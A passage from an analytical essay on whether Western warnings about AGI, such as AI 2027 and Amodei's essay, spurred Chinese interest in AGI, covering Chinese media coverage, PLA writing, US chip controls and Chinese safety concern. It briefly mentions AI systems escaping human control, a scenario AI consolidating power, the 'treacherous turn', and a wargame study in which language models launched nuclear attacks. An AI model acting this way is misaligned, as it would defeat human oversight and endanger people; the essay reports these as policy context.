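Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Views measure readership only roughly, since one person may open several summaries without finishing any. But even if the true figures were half of Duff's estimates, the essays would have reached far more people than the few thousand who work on AI policy in China.

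Duff attributes the growth in coverage over time partly to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. If he is right, a demonstration of Chinese AI capability led readers to the Western warnings, the reverse of what the alerting argument describes. *Situational Awareness* received a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, because the hedge fund Aschenbrenner had since started was making high returns. Some of those readers were probably looking for investment ideas.

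The coverage was mostly respectful. The day after Amodei published his essay, AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, told its readers both that humanity was about to gain "powers beyond imagination" and that this power was a sword of Damocles. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he prominently supports American controls on chip exports to China and his essay describes the Communist Party as a grave threat.

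Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning the writer took no position on the essay's content. He considers this serious and sympathetic engagement. Some of it surely was, but technology accounts also publish neutral summaries when they want to be first with the news and have no opinion of their own, so neutrality is weak evidence of what the writer believed.

Early reactions to *AI 2027* were more divided. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a LessWrong post, examined nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025. Some Chinese writers treated the scenario as a real forecast, while others dismissed it as scaremongering. On Zhihu, two contributors called it "semi-science fiction", and some suspected that the forecasters wanted to sway American policy. Readers who saw the forecast as lobbying did not learn from it that AGI is valuable, so for them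 the warning failed at the belief step.

The same post suggests that coverage by state-affiliated outlets was thinner than it first appears. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, carried items on *AI 2027* and on Amodei's essay. Its *AI 2027* article was written by AI Era and had already run on WeChat and on Sina Finance, a commercial site. All three versions appeared within a day or so of the scenario's release. An editor evidently thought the article would interest readers, but republishing a popular account's work is not evidence of official interest. The only other state-affiliated source Duff found was the state-backed think tank that discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew the fewest articles, though its subject, how rival states might stop each other from building superintelligence, should interest a government most.

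### The missing passages about China

Chinese writers often removed or softened the parts that cast China as the adversary. They did this most to Amodei's essay, perhaps because it criticises the Communist Party most directly. Only 43 per cent of Duff's sources (about 26) mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing. Given the shares for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, roughly half of the 19 articles on the other two works must have mentioned it.

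Some of the changes were small. A headhunting firm that translated Amodei's essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another outlet discussed the misuse of AI to seize power but left out Amodei's specific worry about the Chinese government. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation that omitted the paragraph singling out the CCP but kept Amodei's general account of how authoritarian rulers could abuse AI.

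AI Era announced a doomsday timeline in the headline of its article on *AI 2027*. The article's summary began with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 and ended in December 2027, when a system called Agent-5 is consolidating power and people have a few months left to control their future. The summary left out China's large part in the original scenario, in which China steals an American model and builds a national effort around a fictional company called DeepCent.

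A Bilibili user posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo and one of his co-authors on the site, China's nearest equivalent to YouTube. The excerpt ended before the discussions of a race with China and of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Viewers therefore heard the forecast of rapid progress but little about the rivalry or the danger. Someone who believes that warnings about AI risk alerted China to AGI's strategic value would worry most about this version, but it had only 844 views.

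Other writers found ways to keep the politics. One labelled *AI 2027* a science fiction article and retold the whole story, including the race and the model theft. The post reached an audience of 24 in its first two weeks. A blogger who may live outside China used a slang name for the country, "East Big" (东大). Another writer, on Tencent News, kept the scenario's line that China "fully awakens" in mid-2026 and joked that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

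No editor has publicly explained these choices, but self-censorship fits the evidence better than a state order. Censors who wanted to hide the political content would have begun by blocking the originals, but all four works remained freely accessible in mainland China. The *AI 2027* website opened without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the party and Chinese AI systems that betray it. The cuts also varied between outlets, and a state order would probably have made them uniform. On Zhihu, users argued openly about the scenario's portrayal of China, many of them angrily, and a few wanted Beijing to take a harder line against the United States or to "reunite" with Taiwan.

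Writers in China know they can lose their account over a sensitive passage, so they cut such passages without being told to. This self-censorship is still an effect of state control. Duff adds an ordinary editorial motive, since people who follow AI accounts would rather read about new technology than diplomacy. Neither he nor the LessWrong post could rule out official guidance at a particular outlet.

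The omissions were never complete, and they don't seem to have become a rule. In August 2026 Sina Finance ran an opinion column by Yu Huashen, a fund manager in Hong Kong, under the title *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"). Yu summarised *Situational Awareness*, quoted the 2023 extinction statement, and cited American chip controls and the contest over data centres as signs of a dangerous race. He wanted governments to track advanced chips and agree on safety limits modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. He did not present China as a villain, which may be why the column could discuss the rivalry.

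The LessWrong post suggests using censorship as a gauge of official thinking. If Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of domestic discussion and issue its own message about AGI. More than a year later, Duff found no coherent state narrative about AGI, which is modest evidence that the leadership did not yet treat it as strategically sensitive. But a government that did value AGI might leave foreign sites open so that its engineers could read everything the Americans publish.

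### Power and danger without the rivalry

These cuts matter for the alerting argument, which depends on a rival learning that AGI would let one state dominate the others. In AI Era's timeline, a machine takes over the world, so readers would learn that people might soon lose control of their future, but not that Americans were planning to use AI to get ahead of China. Officials have much less reason to pursue AGI if they expect it to escape everyone's control than if they expect it to give Washington power over Beijing. The typical Chinese summary was therefore probably less likely to encourage a race than the English original.

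This is only partly reassuring, because Chinese officials could already see the rivalry in American export controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022. Someone who read an abridged account of superintelligence could easily have filled in the missing competitor. The originals were also easy to find online, and the Chinese writers in the LessWrong sample seem to have worked directly from the English. An official who cared about the subject could have had a staff member read the full text.

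It is also unclear from the summaries which message affected readers more. Duff reported how many sources mentioned competition, but not how many explained why AI might escape control or how many emphasized the wealth and military strength it could bring. The examples suggest that Chinese writers liked doomsday headlines as much as writers elsewhere. One Zhihu user understood the danger, comparing humanity to passengers discussing dinner while their car was already going off a cliff, but a single comment doesn't show how a million people reacted.

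### How an essay might reach a ministry

Duff's suggestion that such ideas filter through to regulators relies on the work of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan traced the phrases and requirements in China's finished AI rules back to their sources. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event creates a problem, and the views of Xi and the party determine how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue about solutions in what he calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. Proposals often go back and forth between the layers.

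Sheehan's best-documented case is about delivery drivers. Chinese sociologists, drawing on American academic work on algorithms, had spent years studying how food-delivery apps set routes and pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in an exposé of drivers who ran red lights to meet the apps' deadlines. The article caused a public outcry, which state media joined. Eleven months later the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms that required companies to protect such workers. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan reports that advisers who helped draft the rules told him the article had prompted them, but comparable testimony is missing for AGI.

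Foreign material entered the debate over the deepfake rules more directly. The first article about deepfakes in Chinese state media, in August 2018, reported on an American military research project, and nearly all the early coverage cited American work. The technology company Tencent, which had plans for AI-generated entertainment, proposed the gentler term "deep synthesis" in a May 2020 report. No state outlet had used the phrase before. In January 2022 the regulator put it in the title of its draft rules, though Sheehan could not establish how the regulator came to adopt it.

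Regulators are open to such influence because they lack expertise. Sheehan found that they may consult more than a hundred outside specialists on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. He names Xue Lan of Tsinghua University among the scholars who stand out in Chinese debates on AI governance. In April 2026 Xue spoke on a panel about AI and human extinction hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders, and a prominent Chinese commentary on the event appeared on several sites. So at least one person with a recognised voice in Chinese policy knows the Western warnings well and would not have needed a WeChat summary to hear of them.

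All this makes it plausible that a Western argument about AGI could reach a Chinese ministry within a year or so, but it is much less clear that the argument could make China race to build AGI. Sheehan studied rules that restrict the AI industry and deliberately left out policies that promote it. His cases are about an internet regulator whose main concern is online content, and each began with a domestic problem, either a news app that ignored the party's priorities or a viral video that put one actress's face on another. Foreign ideas then helped officials decide how to respond.

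A decision to commit large amounts of money and chips to AGI would go through different offices from those that regulate AI, and would probably need Xi's approval. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the details of AI regulation, though Xi sets the general direction and nobody contradicts his stated wishes. The known channel is better suited to safety warnings than to news of AGI's strategic value, because regulators consult scholars and lawyers for advice on harms.

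Western warnings can also change meaning in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that this blurs the extreme risks that English speakers call AI safety with cybersecurity and the control of politically sensitive content. If an adviser reported Western fears of runaway AI, an official might group them with hacking and subversion.

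Nobody has measured what officials read, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Duff counted articles and views, and his suggestion that contributors to AI Era and similar accounts "may have significant influence" on policymakers is a conjecture. No survey breaks down those accounts' readers by profession, and no adviser has publicly traced a Chinese decision on AGI to one of the four essays. Duff's study is therefore some evidence about whether the warnings reached decision-makers, but almost none about whether decision-makers believed or acted on them.

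### Two military professors on AGI

One text from inside the Chinese state does discuss AGI at length. On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), printed an article whose title translates as "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, which trains the army's most senior commanders, wrote it. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer system for war games. Xi once signed an order awarding him a military merit citation.

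The professors use *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term whose meaning is often in doubt, for a machine that can match people, not a versatile chatbot. An editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, and the professors spell out the Chinese term once, then use the English letters "AGI".

They argue that AGI would react faster than people and know more, make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against, and above all speed up science and technology. They reject a view they attribute to many people, that large AI models only improve existing weapons and may disappoint as cyberweapons did. They conclude that the military must treat AGI as a priority in future operations. Their point about science is close to the usual argument for decisive strategic advantage.

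Rong and Hu expect AGI to spread easily, because it is simple to combine with weapons and easier to obtain than nuclear, chemical or biological technology. They never claim that the first country to build it would rule the rest. Cheap equipment based on AGI could set off a new arms race among smaller countries, as drones have begun to. They also think AGI could make war more likely, since a strong advantage in attack would make striking first the best defence.

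Rong and Hu are equally doubtful that AGI could be the ultimate deterrent that nuclear weapons are. They argue that an AGI weapon would frighten an enemy less if people kept the authority to fire it, but that giving up that authority would let machines decide who lived and died. They cite a war-gaming experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks even when their instructions were neutral. They credit it to Cornell University, but the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution, and had posted the paper on a website that Cornell hosts. News reports often made the same mistake, so the two professors probably learned of this Western research from the press, much as Duff's readers learned of Amodei's essay.

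Rong and Hu also quote Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who signed the 2023 extinction statement, as saying he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They add that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI, and ask whether anyone could control it. They draw on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's arguments that machines skilled in language could change the course of history, and that computers would not need killer robots because they could get people to pull the trigger.

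This is the clearest known case of catastrophic-risk advocacy reaching the Chinese military, but it does not show that the warnings taught the professors to value AGI. They mention Hinton when they discuss losing control, and they name no Western writer when they argue that AGI would transform the battlefield. Their use of Harari comes closer to what the alerting argument predicts. He was warning about manipulation, and they go on to ask whether an army could break an enemy's will to fight without bloodshed, at far lower cost. They present this as a danger from malicious people, but a staff officer could read it as a suggestion.

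Three of the four works in Duff's study came out after January 2025, too late to have influenced Rong and Hu. They don't mention the fourth, *Situational Awareness*, or the American commission's call two months earlier for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. In *PLA Watch #1* (2025), Lyle Morris and Jie Gao of the Asia Society instead connect growing discussion of AGI among Chinese military analysts with o3, a new OpenAI model. They give no evidence for the link, though it would fit Beijing's earlier pattern of reacting to products.

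### How much weight the article carries

*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads and which commands the armed forces, and it prints nothing without institutional approval. Jaehwan Lim, who analysed more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), argues that such texts show which positions the institution has repeatedly endorsed but cannot reveal what officers privately believe. A signed forum article in which two professors raise many open questions shows only that the editors considered the subject suitable for officers to think about.

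One part of the article, Rong and Hu's insistence that AI must stay under human control, is official doctrine by Lim's test of repetition. Lim found that the number of articles asserting a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper already held this position in 2018, so the position cannot be a response to the warnings of 2023. It is also mainly about who is responsible for decisions in war, which is a different worry from Hinton's.

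The claim that AGI would be revolutionary has no such backing. The article was one of 2,513 touching on AI or unmanned systems that the newspaper published in 2025. Rong and Hu were also arguing against an opinion they thought was widespread, which suggests that many military readers at the time did not share their belief in AGI's power.

According to Morris and Gao, other, more optimistic PLA-affiliated researchers drew instead on Western scholars of deterrence such as Alex Wilner and Heather Williams. These researchers argued that AI could make relations between rivals more stable by improving perception and signalling, but they acknowledged that AI might also reward a first strike and called for arms control to cover it. Morris and Gao conclude that the PLA had not settled on a view of how AI would affect deterrence.

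Most Chinese military writing is more practical. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Their main subject was the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Supplies, transport and maintenance came second. The PLA's writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms and officers who do not understand AI. They paid little attention to AI escaping control or to the risk of escalation, both of which trouble Rong and Hu.

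Wang and colleagues work at a RAND centre devoted to the geopolitics of AGI, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a wider Chinese debate about it. They caution that journals may not reflect what the army does, and their sample would not include secret studies. But if the warnings had persuaded the PLA that AGI would decide the next war, some sign of that belief should have appeared in the journal articles they reviewed from the six months after Rong and Hu's piece came out. Chinese military authors were still writing mostly about faster targeting and better logistics.

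## Warnings, Washington's race policy and Beijing's response

Western warnings could have affected Beijing even if no Chinese official ever read one. They might have persuaded American officials, who then acted against China, and Beijing might have concluded from those actions that AGI was worth having. Such actions can be more convincing than essays, because a government that stops its own companies from selling to one of their largest markets gives up a lot of money, and a rival may well wonder what it expects to gain.

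Warnings could have alerted China through American policy only if ideas about AGI shaped that policy. Beijing must also have learned something about AGI from it, not merely that Washington was hostile or that foreign suppliers were unreliable.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Some of the officials responsible came from institutions close to the AI risk community. Transformer, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, the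 RAND Corporation and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little reason to invent a story that was awkward for the foundation.

Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces the ideas behind them to two sources in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. One is "compute governance", the view that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it runs on, which first became popular among people working on AI alignment. They worried at first about anyone who might misuse advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that they feared might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The other is the idea of "choke points", products that a rival needs and cannot make. Triolo thinks former CSET staff heavily influenced Jake Sullivan,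 Biden's national security adviser.

These accounts show that people who knew the arguments about AGI were in a position to use them. They are weaker evidence that the arguments decided the policy, because the administration had other reasons to act. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies that multiply a country's strength, including AI. Triolo notes that officials justified the rules by citing supercomputers that could model weapons and China's policy of having civilian firms help the military. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan also said that the first Trump administration had pioneered the method when it blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML.

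China's own actions were part of the American motive. Transformer says Washington's fear of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, cited China's plans and progress when it called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. A government could have followed that advice without having heard of superintelligence.

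The timing also suggests that AGI was a secondary reason in 2022. The controls came a month before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after the chatbot's release, and three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration then tightened the controls repeatedly. When it issued more chip rules in January 2025, TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 model had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner. A supporter of the rules told the magazine, "It matters a lot that the United States gets there before China."

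The change of president is a rough test of how much belief in AGI matters to chip controls. Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". In December 2025 Trump said he would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the critics' case depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Belief in AGI therefore seems to affect how strict an administration wants the controls to be. But an administration can impose controls without it, as this one did in April 2025 when it banned sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. Nvidia's lobbying may also explain some of the later loosening.

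The evidence suggests that ideas about AGI made the controls stricter and kept them focused on AI, but that military and commercial rivalry with China would probably have produced some controls anyway.

### From warning to race advocacy

American officials took up only part of the risk community's message. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence can overpower all the others, from an "extinction doctrine", in which nobody can control it. The two largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance but disagree about whether its makers will stay in control, so someone who is confident that they will can move from the extinction doctrine to the dominance doctrine.

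Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was the most influential work to accept the danger and treat it as a reason for America to win. He thought a lead of mere months might be decisive, and that the military advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. Once China saw that it was going to lose, Washington would offer to stay out of its affairs and share the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei proposed a similar strategy in 2024, which he credited to a RAND draft. Democracies would scale up quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer those rivals a share of the gains.

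In his last days in office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed in the AI race.

The clearest case of an official body advocating a race to AGI came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made AGI its top recommendation. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, arguing that Chinese progress might surprise them at any time and that they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it.

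Axios also asked Kuiken about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". He accepted that AGI would be powerful but left its dangers for later. According to the alerting argument, an official in Beijing would react to a warning in the same way, but the clearest example is this one from Washington.

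The source of the commission's ideas is less certain. Its proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and closely resembles it, but Kuiken did not mention the essay when he explained his reasons. The commission did little to argue its case. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the race. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Obsolete found no evidence for this in the report. The commission also defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. If the risk community's ideas did reach the commissioners, they seem to have arrived without the arguments behind them.

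### Who gained from the race

Some of the people promoting a race stood to profit from it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China, and both won large contracts. Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it soon managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Kuiken expected the government to carry out his project through contracts with AI companies.

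Companies also used the race to argue against regulation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the White House, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the submission and cited it to support every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

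Profit explains the race talk better than it explains the chip controls. The controls hurt Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the makers of chip equipment. Triolo puts the cost to the industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Nvidia publicly opposed the controls. AI developers such as Anthropic had more to gain, because their Chinese competitors would have fewer chips, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep the controls. Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, now runs Anthropic's national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He joined the company after the controls were imposed, and the move does not show why he supported them, but a reader in Beijing could easily conclude that the American government and its AI companies were pursuing the same goal.

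### What Beijing could learn from the controls

The controls also harmed American interests, so Beijing had reason to take them seriously, but it was less clear what to infer from them. Washington justified them by citing weapons and military advantage, not AGI. A Chinese official who distrusted those reasons could conclude that the Americans wanted to hold back China's economy in general, and had targeted AI because they had the most leverage there.

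Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that his team had considered the risk of retaliation before it acted, and had chosen a "small yard, high fence" (a few technologies, tightly guarded) to limit it. China eventually retaliated in kind. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing restricted American access to more and more critical minerals and rare earths. A government would respond to trade restrictions this way whatever it thought of AI.

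Chinese leaders took the controls seriously. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that in late 2022 the controls seemed to pose a major, "even existential", risk to Chinese AI. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls, and the economy was doing badly, with growth falling to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment above 21 per cent by June 2023. Singer and Sheehan think that these pressures together led the government to loosen its grip on AI companies. For example, the internet regulator proposed in April 2023 that chatbots be trained only on truthful and accurate data, which was practically impossible, but it had softened the rules by July after scholars and companies complained.

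It is therefore hard to say what the controls did by themselves. Beijing could have learned from them that advanced AI matters, that China must make its own chips, or both.

China's leaders had much less need of the first lesson, because the State Council had made AI a national priority five years earlier. ChatGPT soon gave them a far more vivid reason to care about large models. The controls may still have added something, because they singled out the processors used to train such models and so hinted at which part of AI the Americans valued most. Officials may have been taking that hint when Beijing's city government put computing power first in its May 2023 measures on general AI, and one document called the need for it "urgent". But a shortage of chips is urgent for anyone who wants chatbots, driverless cars or better hospital software, so the word doesn't show that officials wanted computing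 power for AGI.

The two lessons would also lead to different policies. A government convinced that AGI would determine who rules would concentrate its scarce chips in the few laboratories most likely to build it. A government worried mainly about its suppliers would invest in domestic chips and software, and spread its computing power across many industries. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that China was building up every layer of AI, from chips to applications. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) describes China's aim as a widely useful technology, not AGI. This evidence fits the lesson about chips much better.

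Even that lesson was not new. In May 2016, a year before the State Council's national plan, four Chinese agencies issued a three-year "Internet+" AI plan that already covered AI chips. Singer and Sheehan date a national economic strategy built around self-reliance to between 2020 and 2022. The controls made an old goal more urgent, but no one has reliably measured how much more Beijing spent on chips because of them.

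### Xi's remarks in April 2025

The most authoritative evidence is Xi Jinping's speech at the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025. In the Xinhua summary that CSET translated, Xi called AI a strategic technology and told officials to "face disparities head-on". He said that to "win superiority" China had to strengthen basic research and "concentrate our efforts on mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips". He wanted China to have AI hardware and software that it could control itself and that worked together as one system. He also wanted it to plan computing infrastructure, share more data, and support the industry through taxes, government purchasing and patents. The summary's headline emphasised both self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications.

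Most of this was not new. ChinaTalk compared the summary with the one from the Politburo's previous session on AI, held in 2018, four years before the October 2022 US export controls. It found similar worries about weak basic research and dependence on foreign technology, and similar confidence in China's data and market. The 2025 summary put more stress on applications, and its language about safety was new.

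According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's success was the most likely reason for the session. Preparing one can take more than three months and up to three rehearsals, so if planning began when the company became famous in January 2025, the session would have taken place around April. The American ban on H20 sales also came in April, probably too late to have prompted the session, though Xi's staff could have adjusted his remarks on chips.

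If Xi had learned from American policy that AGI would bring dominance, he might not have said so in public, so Xinhua's silence on AGI is only modest evidence that he hadn't. But he could have talked about frontier models without giving away any secret, and he chose instead to put applications beside self-reliance at the top of his message. His remarks on chips are strong evidence that Beijing wanted to be independent of American suppliers, but weak evidence that it had adopted Washington's view of AGI.

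### How Chinese readers took the race talk

No official Chinese reply to the commission's Manhattan-style proposal has come to light. Beijing had good reason to ignore it, since it came from an advisory body that risked nothing by making it, and Congress was free to disregard it. Three months later the commissioners were still promoting their report in Washington. A funded programme with a stated aim of dominance would have been much harder for Beijing to dismiss.

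Chinese scholars have paid more attention to what Washington actually did. A June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), includes an essay by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University on the two countries' paths to AGI. He thinks the United States began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016 with the Obama administration's report on the future of AI. His list of later strategies and orders includes the Stargate project's huge data centres and a 2025 programme to use frontier models in science, but not the commission's proposal.

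Lu is wrong about 2016, because the Obama report played down general AI. He seems to have interpreted it in light of recent spending. This is a small example of what we would expect from the indirect route, since American actions had convinced a Chinese expert that Washington had been pursuing AGI for a decade. Lu calls AGI a strategic asset, but he doesn't want China to copy the American approach, which he thinks risks betting everything on one technical path. He prefers spreading AI through the economy. He also says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, which is true only if *tongyong rengong zhineng* means general-purpose AI.

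Triolo believes that officials in Beijing "are certainly now aware" of the idea that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, but have probably not thought through its implications. He has followed Chinese technology policy for many years, but this is his impression, not a documented finding. He worries that if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where those companies' chips are made. The idea of decisive strategic advantage would then be dangerous even if China never tried to build AGI.

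The American physicist Steve Hsu heard little alarm when he met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024, two years after the controls. On his podcast, in a passage quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, he described "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise, and that China would manage to train its AI despite the chip war. Gwern had gone further and taken Hsu's account to mean that China had no interest in an AI race. Neither version comes from officials, but if the controls had persuaded Chinese leaders that AGI would decide the future, the investors and engineers needed to build it should have noticed some change by then.

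### Did the controls slow China more than they roused it?

Supporters can accept that the controls annoyed Beijing and still defend them. They can argue that ChatGPT would soon have alarmed the Chinese government anyway, so the controls did little to change its ambitions but greatly reduced its ability to pursue them, which depends on chips.

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, which produced excellent models despite them. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Triolo points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. But DeepSeek's early success is a poor test of the controls. Singer and Sheehan explain that the first controls had only a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the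 rules. By mid-2025 chip shortages were more serious and may have delayed DeepSeek's next model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that year that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic benefits from the controls, but his point is reasonable.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that progress towards AGI depends on a country's ambition multiplied by its computing power, and that the controls made China 20 per cent more ambitious but left it with 30 per cent less computing power. China would then progress at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the rate it would have had without the controls. Its ambition would have to rise by about 43 per cent to make up for the missing chips. If Chinese manufacturers later reduced the shortfall to 10 per cent and the extra ambition remained, the figure would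 become 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and China would be moving faster than it would have without the controls. The controls might therefore slow China for several years and speed it up afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when AGI arrives and what the United States does with the time gained, which is why people who expect AGI soon tend to favour strict controls.

The calculation leaves out the effect on Chinese people who want their government to be careful. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". According to her account, reported in Transformer, a Chinese participant said this opening line made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

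## The same warnings as a source of caution in China

The Chinese participant who complained about American talk of dominance was defending a cause that has prominent supporters in China. Several of the country's best-known computer scientists have warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Xi Jinping raised the possibility in July 2026. These warnings are the basis for the main rival to the alerting argument, that Western warnings taught Chinese scientists and officials to fear AGI as well as want it. If so, China might have been just as ambitious but less careful had the West stayed silent.

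Footnotes, shared signatures and recorded meetings support the view that the warnings encouraged caution in China. This is better evidence than there is for the claim that they encouraged China to pursue AGI.

| Date | Evidence of concern | Identifiable Western source | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Paper on AGI risks by Gao Wen and colleagues | Bostrom and other cited authors | None |
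| 2023–2026 | Five International Dialogues on AI Safety | Western co-signatories | None |
| February 2025 | Launch of a Chinese AI safety body, CnAISDA | British and American safety institutes | None |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None documented | Guidance only |
| February 2026 | Zeng Yi's interview on superintelligence | An open letter of October 2025 | None |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | None named | Political direction, not a rule |

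### Scientists who had read Bostrom

Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI. Three years later, he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes their argument that AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the result "will inevitably be catastrophic".

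The paper's references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a 2016 paper on AI safety that Amodei co-wrote. Gao and his colleagues also borrowed Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the point at which a machine that obeyed while weak may stop obeying, and his four ways of giving a machine safe motives. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls their paper muddled. For example, Gao and his colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms for teaching machines human values, then call the task extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

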